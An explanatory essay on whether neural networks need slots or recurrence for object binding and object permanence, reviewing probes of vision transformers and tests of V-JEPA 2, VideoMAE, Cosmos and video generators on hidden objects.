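Peters and Kriegeskorte also doubt that slots are a good model of how people represent objects. After a brief look at several objects, people sometimes combine the colour of one with the shape of another (an illusory conjunction), which is hard to explain if each object has its own units. People can also forget one feature of an object while remembering another. And they represent objects less precisely as the number of objects grows, whereas a network with 11 slots has no obvious reason to represent three objects better than ten, though it would have no slot for a twelfth.

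A shared population might behave more like people. Suppose each object gets a random pattern of +1 and −1 across N units, and the network stores a feature of size 1 by multiplying it by the object's pattern and adding the result to the total. To read the feature back, it multiplies the total by the same pattern and averages over the units. The answer is the right value plus interference from the other objects, with a typical size of

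√((m − 1) / N)

for m objects. With 100 units, that is 0.1 for two objects, 0.2 for five and 0.3 for ten. Memory gets worse gradually, with no fixed limit, and the errors consist of other objects' features, which is roughly what an illusory conjunction is.

This is only a sketch of why the idea is attractive. A slot network could also show gradual limits if its slots shared some resource. The tests of Loci-Looped and iSEE measured how well each tracked objects, not whether either fails in the way people do.

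### Self-attention as routing

Slots may also be unnecessary for engineering purposes. The main evidence comes from vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small patches and update each patch's features through self-attention. For patch i, the network calculates

y_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j, where a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l / √d)

The lists q, k and v are learned transformations of the patches' current features, and d is the length of q and k. The weight a_ij determines how much patch j contributes to patch i. The softmax runs across the patches that supply the information, whereas in slot attention it runs across the slots.

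In a convolution, the corresponding weight w(d) depends only on the distance and direction between two positions and is the same for every image. In self-attention, the weight depends on what the patches contain. Suppose a patch of the ball scores 3 with another ball patch and 0 with a patch of the box. The first patch takes 95% of its information from the other ball patch and 5% from the box patch. If those other two patches swap positions in the next image, each keeps its weight, ignoring any effect of position on the scores.

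Peters and Kriegeskorte argue that object vision needs routing, which means rapidly changing which units influence which others while the network processes an image. Self-attention provides a form of routing in a single forward pass. A classic MLP or CNN has no such mechanism, although its nonlinear units can pass some signals and block others.

### Objects in a transformer without slots

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether pretrained vision transformers learn which image patches belong to the same object. They left the networks unchanged and trained a small probe on their features to classify pairs of patches in photographs of everyday scenes as "same object" or "different". Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. With features from DINOv2-Large, a transformer trained without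 labels to give consistent responses to altered views of the same picture, the probe was right 90.2% of the time.

The result depended on training, so self-attention alone doesn't guarantee binding. Transformers trained on ImageNet labels reached 84.2%, and those trained to match images with captions reached 82.9%. Transformers trained by masked autoencoding, the gap-filling method that gave ConvNeXt networks human-like grouping, reached only 76.3%.

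A probe that compared patches directly did better than one that first assigned each patch to a category, which suggests that the network distinguishes individual objects as well as kinds of object. In a test with four identical red cars, the researchers subtracted the features of one car's patches from those of the matching patches on the other three. The differences formed three clusters, one for each of the other cars. The network thus represented the cars along different directions in a shared population, much like the (x + y, x − y) scheme, although nobody had designed it to do this.

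The network also seems to use this information. When Li and colleagues shuffled the binding part of the features among patches, a measure of how well another network could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Adding the correct binding information raised it to 37.0%. Shuffling also increased the loss on DINOv2's original training task, so binding apparently helps with that task.

Li and colleagues conclude that better training objectives or small changes to transformers might fix binding failures without explicit slots. This position is attractive because slot attention is an extra module that adds its own training and scaling difficulties, and someone usually has to choose the number of slots. A transformer can learn binding from ordinary images as a by-product of training and has no built-in limit on the number of objects. Li and colleagues also present their result as a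 challenge to the view that binding requires recurrence, since each image passes through the network only once.

### How far the binding extends

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without linking the far ends of anything. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the signal changes with distance. The probability that the probe assigns two patches of one object to the same object roughly follows

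P(d) = a · e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and c is the level that remains at long range. For DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the probability on one dataset fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with λ at about 5.5. At long range, then, the probe leaned slightly towards calling two parts of the same object different objects. Accuracy on pairs from the same object was 97.5% for the smallest objects and 61.6% for the largest.

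The information that remains at long range seems to reflect an object's class more than its individual identity. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, about twice the gap that simple feature similarity would produce. This would be a serious problem for tracking one of several identical balls.

Singal found no such weakness for occlusion. Among objects of similar size, binding was 0.3 points higher for partly covered objects than for uncovered ones in DINOv3, and 1.3 points lower in DINOv2. Without matching for size, it was 8 to 10 points higher for partly covered objects, but these also tended to be larger and more central. An occluder therefore does little to weaken the binding of the parts that remain visible, which should help amodal completion, since grouping those parts is one of its first steps.

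A network that groups an object's visible parts may not represent the hidden part. If a bar shows on both sides of a box, for example, the network may link the two ends without representing anything between them. The image patch showing the box could in principle also carry information about the bar behind it, but the probes were trained on outlines of visible objects, so they could not detect this.

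A completely hidden ball has no patches to bind, so a transformer that receives only the current frame does no better with the two screens than any other network without memory. An object file would have to keep the ball's identity and position until it reappeared. iSEE uses slots to keep that record, but it takes its image features from a version of DINOv2, so its success is evidence for slots and self-attention together. A transformer that receives several frames at once can instead use the patches that showed the ball before it disappeared, because they are still part of its input.

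## What current video models keep of a hidden object

The most widely used video models today are transformers, not classic MLPs or CNNs. They are still relevant to the argument about memory because many of them receive a whole clip at once, including the frames that show the ball before it goes behind the box. If such a model loses track of the ball, missing information can't be the reason. The same is true of a CNN with filters that extend over time, as long as its window includes frames from before the ball disappears.

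Two models of this kind are Meta's V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE. Both learn by filling in missing parts of a clip in one pass, without loops. The video generator Cosmos-Predict1, from Nvidia, by contrast, produces a video piece by piece. It computes each piece from the earlier ones, including those it produced itself, so the whole system is recurrent. Most other generators are diffusion models, which are also recurrent as whole systems. If a generator remembered the ball, that would therefore not show that a single pass is enough.

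### Measuring surprise

Researchers test video models much as Baillargeon tested infants, by comparing a possible event with an impossible one. They measure the model's prediction error, which they call "surprise", instead of looking time.

In *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark from computer-generated films in sets of four. In the simplest films about permanence, a screen rises in front of one or two objects and then drops. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible films, and changes from one to two or from two to one in the two impossible films. A model passes if its total plausibility rating is higher for the possible pair than for the impossible pair.

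The possible and impossible pairs contain exactly the same frames in different combinations. Suppose a network rates each frame separately. Let b₁ and b₂ be its total ratings for the beginnings with one and two objects, and e₁ and e₂ its ratings for the endings. The totals are then

possible: (b₁ + e₁) + (b₂ + e₂)

impossible: (b₁ + e₂) + (b₂ + e₁)

These are always equal, so a network that receives one frame at a time can only guess.

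Riochet and colleagues trained two baseline networks, one of them a CNN, to predict later frames. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), the baseline error rate on permanence was as low as 33% when the number of objects changed in plain view. When the change happened behind a screen, the error rate was 50%, the same as guessing.

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, did far better. It has an encoder E, which turns small blocks of video into lists of features, and a predictor P. In training, a program removes part of each clip, and the predictor estimates the features of the missing part. The loss is the total absolute difference

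L = ‖P(E(visible part)) − E′(whole clip)‖₁

over the missing blocks, where E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. To measure surprise, researchers remove the later frames instead and compare the prediction with the features of what actually happens.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, report that V-JEPA picked out the impossible film in 98% of IntPhys pairs. On the permanence films, a smaller version averaged 85.7%, compared with 51.4% for untrained copies of the same network. Accuracy stayed above 70% on every property even when the training set contained only 128 hours of unique video. V-JEPA has no slots or gated memory, and it was not trained on films like these.

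This result best supports the view that a general-purpose network can acquire permanence from ordinary video, but Garrido and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They chose the number of past frames that gave each model its best score on each property, and V-JEPA typically processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. Like people, V-JEPA was less accurate when the impossible event happened behind an occluder.

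A harder benchmark gave a very different picture. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, used realistic scenes, longer occlusions and cameras that sometimes turn away. Guessing gives 50% in every column:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, all films | Permanence, fixed camera | Permanence, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
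| Cosmos-Predict1 | 85.4% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 41.2% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 50.0% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 100% | 99.3% |

The models' scores are slightly inflated because each is the best of several runs with different settings, and the scores in the permanence columns come from small sets of films. Bordes and colleagues give the greater demand on short-term memory as one likely reason for the drop. Another possibility is that a moving camera and a detailed background cause so much prediction error that one missing ball hardly changes the total. A surprise score covers the whole picture, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

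### Reading the hidden region

Xie and Alanwar therefore measured only what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the hidden region. They generated pairs of simple films in which a ball rolls along a row. Partway through, the ball keeps rolling in one film and vanishes in the other. From that moment on, they removed the strip containing the ball's path from the model's input, so the visible parts of the two films are identical.

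The predictor fills in the missing strip, and the researchers compare its prediction with the encoder's features for each complete film. If the prediction is closer to the film with the ball, they count the scene as "present". They repeat this for 60 scenes at steps of 0.27 seconds. As a control, they use films that never contained a ball. They also calculate the score a system would get by copying the last features it had for the ball.

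The table gives the percentage of scenes counted as "present" for ViT-H, the version of V-JEPA 2 that does best on IntPhys:

| Seconds since the ball was last visible | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% | 0% |
| Moving ball, copy of the last view | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% | 8% |
| Moving ball, control | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary ball | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% | 25% |
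| Stationary ball, copy of the last view | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Stationary ball, control | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% | 2% |

A moving ball disappears from V-JEPA 2's prediction after a single step. This happens equally fast in a larger and a smaller version of the model, and the size of the ball makes no difference. The films contain no occluder, only a strip missing from the input. The memory of the ball therefore can't have been overwritten by the features of a box, and that overwriting is the problem gates address.

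The encoder isn't the weak point either. A simple classifier using its features always distinguished the film with the ball from the film without it. In another test, a visible box closed over the ball, and for the next 3.5 seconds the encoder's features for the box still showed whether it held a ball in 91 to 100% of cases. The predictor made almost no use of this information. When a moving box opened after half a second, the predictor's output was closer to "ball inside" in 5% of scenes, falling to 2% after one second and zero after two. For a stationary box, the figure was never above 17%.

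A model that scores 0% can still keep some trace of the ball. Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lies along the line from "absent" (0) to "present" (1). Half a second after a moving ball vanished, the prediction was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 for the control and 0.87 for the copy. Most scenes counted as "absent" because 0.43 is below the midpoint, but it is well above the value for a prediction with no memory. The loss may exaggerate the contrast. As with the bar of uncertain length, the median minimises absolute error, so if the evidence made the ball 40% likely in every scene, the best single prediction would be empty background every time.

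### The same weights with less to look at

In one variation, the researchers let the ball come back into view in the last four frames. The result changed only for the step just before the ball returned, rising from 0% to 15%. The predictor seems to fill a gap mainly from what is next to it in space and time, rather than from what was there earlier.

If so, removing those neighbours should help. V-JEPA's training hides about 90% of each clip, whereas the main test hid only a narrow strip. Xie and Alanwar ran another test in which the ball was visible for 2.1 seconds before it entered a region missing from every frame. With the rest of the picture intact, ViT-H kept the ball in 52% of scenes after one step and 30% after two. When they removed a random 90% of the surroundings, it kept the ball in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, and then in only 27%.

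The weights were the same in both cases, so ViT-H can keep track of a hidden ball for about a second but doesn't when it can get an answer more easily from the surroundings. The other two versions lost track of the ball within 0.3 seconds even with 90% removed. Xie and Alanwar treat the explanation as a hypothesis because other training with the same kind of mask produced longer memory.

### Predicting pixels and predicting the next piece

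VideoMAE, which predicts missing pixels instead of features, did worse than V-JEPA 2. Its large version reconstructed only the biggest ball, and only for about 0.3 seconds. The smaller versions barely reconstructed it.

Cosmos assigns a probability to each possible next piece of video, so it needs a different test. Xie and Alanwar used scenes in which a box closed over a ball and later opened. They compared the probability Cosmos gave to a piece showing the ball inside with the probability it gave to a piece showing an empty box. In their main control, the ball rolled out of the picture just as the box closed. When the box was stationary, the probability of a ball relative to an empty box was higher than in the control in 97% of scenes after 1.07 seconds and in 87% after 2.13 seconds. When the box moved, the figures were 53% and 23%.

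The result depends heavily on the control. When the control was a box that had never been near a ball, Cosmos appeared to retain information about the ball in the moving box in at least 90% of scenes. But evidently any ball earlier in the film makes another ball more likely later, wherever the first one went. The test also supplied the true earlier frames, so it did not measure whether Cosmos would retain information about the ball while generating a film from its own output.

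### Training a model to remember

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor of ViT-H for another 3,000 steps on new films in which a ball entered a box that later opened. The loss often covered the inside of the opened box. The training took less than an hour on one processor. Before it, the predictor placed the ball in the moving box in 5% of scenes at the shortest delay; afterwards, it did so in 100% of scenes at every delay up to 2.93 seconds. Both controls stayed at 0%. With backgrounds from real video, the predictor placed the ball in the box in 85 to 97% of scenes.

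The training films came from the same program as the test, so success on the test is less impressive than it sounds. Training also seems to have taught the predictor a fixed expectation that the ball would be there. When the last frames of the test with the missing strip showed that the ball was gone, the predictor still mostly filled the gap with a ball for up to 1.6 seconds.

The new training raised the model's IntPhys score too, but so did three other kinds of training that left it unable to remember a ball in a box:

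| Extra training for ViT-H | IntPhys | Ball in a closed box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | at most 17% |
| Predicting the inside of opened boxes | 93.3% | 100% |
| Similar films, without that task | 94.3% | at most 30% |
| Films in which nothing moves | 93.8% | at most 30% |
| Films in which objects jump at random | 88.7% | at most 30% |

Films in which objects jumped to a new place in every frame raised the score by 4.5 points, even though they can't teach a model where a hidden object is. Part of the gain apparently comes from familiarity with the look of computer-generated scenes. The ranking of the methods also changed with the scoring rule. These results weaken the case based on V-JEPA's 98% score but don't refute it, because Xie and Alanwar could not reproduce the published scores when they approximated the original rule.

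Real hands were harder. The researchers added artificial coins to videos of open palms that then closed. Even the encoder lost the object, and a classifier could tell whether a closed hand held a coin only 56 to 59% of the time. A predictor trained on hands that either held a coin or never had one learned to predict a coin in any hand that had shown one. It predicted a coin in 75% of the hands that held one and in all of those from which the coin had been removed before the hand closed. Training the encoder as well, with examples of removed coins, corrected this on a test set of only eight new events, but it also lowered the IntPhys score to about 29%, far below chance.

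Models can also learn some persistence from ordinary video. After 16,000 more steps of training with V-JEPA's usual type of mask, a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 kept a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, but not a stationary one. Adding masks that hide a region only from some moment onwards made the stationary ball last for the whole test, but a moving ball mostly stayed frozen where it was last visible.

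### Generators that look away

Freezing is also common in video generators. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, tested 23 generators on scenes in which the camera turns away during an event and then comes back. If a cat was about to jump onto a bed, it should be on the bed when the camera returns. Across 9,600 videos, the generators typically resumed the event from the point at which the camera had turned away. Larger models did not do better. In one family, going from 1.3 billion to 14 billion weights lowered the score for the returning object's state from 0.66 to 0.62.

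In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) asked video generators to show processes both in view and hidden, such as water filling a glass while cardboard blocks the view or the lights go out. On average, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro continued the process in 84.6% of videos when it stayed in view and 17.4% when something interrupted the view. The share of videos with no errors fell from 46.2% to 12.4%. That share is lower still in the paper's main results, at 8.7% and 8.1% for the two models.

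The generators could therefore produce many of these events when the view was clear, but not when it was blocked. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) points to a related gap in video diffusion models, which contain physical information that does not appear in the videos they generate. However, these tests require more than object permanence. A generator would fail if the right glass reappeared in the right place with too little water, even though the generator had represented the glass as continuing to exist.

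Adding a memory did not solve the problem in the one case that Ma and colleagues examined. When the camera returned, VMem, a generator that stores earlier views of a scene, accurately reproduced the first frame. Like a memory cell that only holds a value, it kept the old state without updating it for the time that had passed.

The software that runs a video generator can also cause forgetting. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, points out that this software often discards a model's internal state between requests, on the assumption that the model can recompute it. Some models can't, so the network isn't always to blame for a lost object. Discarded state can't explain the V-JEPA 2 results, however, because each of those tests took place within a single clip.

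### Cups, tunnels and human judges

*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, including Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested newer generators and also tried to train object permanence. The team wrote 150 programs that each generate endless variations of one scene. Ninety are about permanence and 60 about solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. In the permanence scenes, for example, objects go through tunnels, a screen moves across a row of objects, or objects are hidden in containers that may swap places. Each film lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half with a written description and has to generate the second half, which contains the crucial event.

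The researchers gave two films from each program to 14 models. Twenty people compared pairs of results without knowing which model had made them, and judged the match with the description, the physics and the permanence of objects together. From 361 comparisons, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system chess players use, with an average of 1,500:

| Model | How it uses the first half | Elo rating |
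|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Makes a new film based on it | 1,724 |
| MiniMax H3 | Makes a new film based on it | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues it | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Makes a new film based on it | 1,650 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Repaints it | 1,518 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues it | 1,457 |
| MAGI-1 | Continues it | 1,248 |

The researchers made their own model, PWM-WROP, by training Cosmos3-Nano, a newer relative of the Cosmos model that Xie and Alanwar tested, on 1.5 million films from the same 150 programs. Its lead over Grok Imagine, the next best model that continues the film, corresponds to winning about 78% of comparisons between the two. It ranked first for objects behind a moving screen and third for both tunnels and containers, but eighth for collisions.

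Targeted training probably helped, but the study doesn't establish by how much. Zhang and colleagues note that the models also differ in architecture. The ranking omits Cosmos3-Nano as it was before the extra training, which would have been the most useful comparison. PWM-WROP had trained on films from every program in the exam, so the result doesn't show that it could handle a new kind of hiding place. The ratings are also relative, so they don't show how often even the best model was right.

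How a model uses the first half affects its rating for reasons unrelated to memory. Seven of the 14 models repaint the film they receive frame by frame, so they have trouble showing anything that happens after it ends. Models that make a new film can more freely produce a coherent event, but they may change the objects.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the ranking. In one scene, three coloured balls roll into parallel tunnels. Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball and lost the order of the lanes. In another scene, a ball lies under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, which then turns 180 degrees. Seedance 2.5 rotated the turntable correctly but then lifted the cup now at the front and showed the ball under it, so the ball had stayed in place while its cup moved to the back. V-JEPA 2 and the older Cosmos model also failed when a container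 carried the ball away. OPNet's designers had found that this case needs a different rule from a ball behind a screen.

### Architecture, training and data

Over a few seconds of video, architecture doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for these models. ViT-H kept or lost the same ball depending on how much of the surroundings it received, and a short period of training completely changed its behaviour in the box test without any change to its architecture. Attention allows the model to carry information forward from earlier frames, but it has to learn to do this in training.

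Ordinary video gives a model little reason to keep track of a hidden object. While a ball is behind a box, the correct prediction for that part of the picture is the box. A model that has lost track of the ball isn't penalized until the ball comes out, or at all if that happens after the clip ends. Training a model to fill in missing regions can penalize it sooner, because the training program can hide a ball that is visible in the original video, but this works only if the model can't infer what is missing from the surroundings. This is one reason why training on Xie and Alanwar's opened boxes achieved so much in so few steps, since only the earlier frames showed what was inside.

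The choice of training videos also matters. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA performed close to chance on IntPhys after training only on short clips of hand movements, and much better after training on instructional videos. Ma and colleagues suspect that generators with a controllable camera freeze their scenes because many of their training videos show a camera moving through an otherwise still scene, but they haven't tested this by changing the videos.

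Some of the newest systems don't rely on the video network to remember hidden objects. *WorldRuler* (2026) keeps a separate record of each object's state, updates it by explicit rules, and uses the record to correct the video during generation. This record works much like an object file or the Kalman filter in a classical tracker. *World Observer* (2026) generates a panoramic video alongside the main one, so things outside the main camera's view keep moving. The panorama handles the case where the camera turns away, but a ball behind a box may be hidden there too. *World Observer* also criticises the common practice of letting a language model judge whether a returning object looks natural, because the model can't check where the object went while it was out of view.

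The most relevant experiment for classic networks would be to give a CNN with filters over time the same training on opened boxes, which none of these studies did. If the CNN learned to place the ball in the moving box, past frames and suitable training would be enough for permanence over a few seconds, without attention or loops. If it failed where the transformer succeeded, that would support Peters and Kriegeskorte's view that a network needs some way to change which of its units influence which others from one moment to the next.
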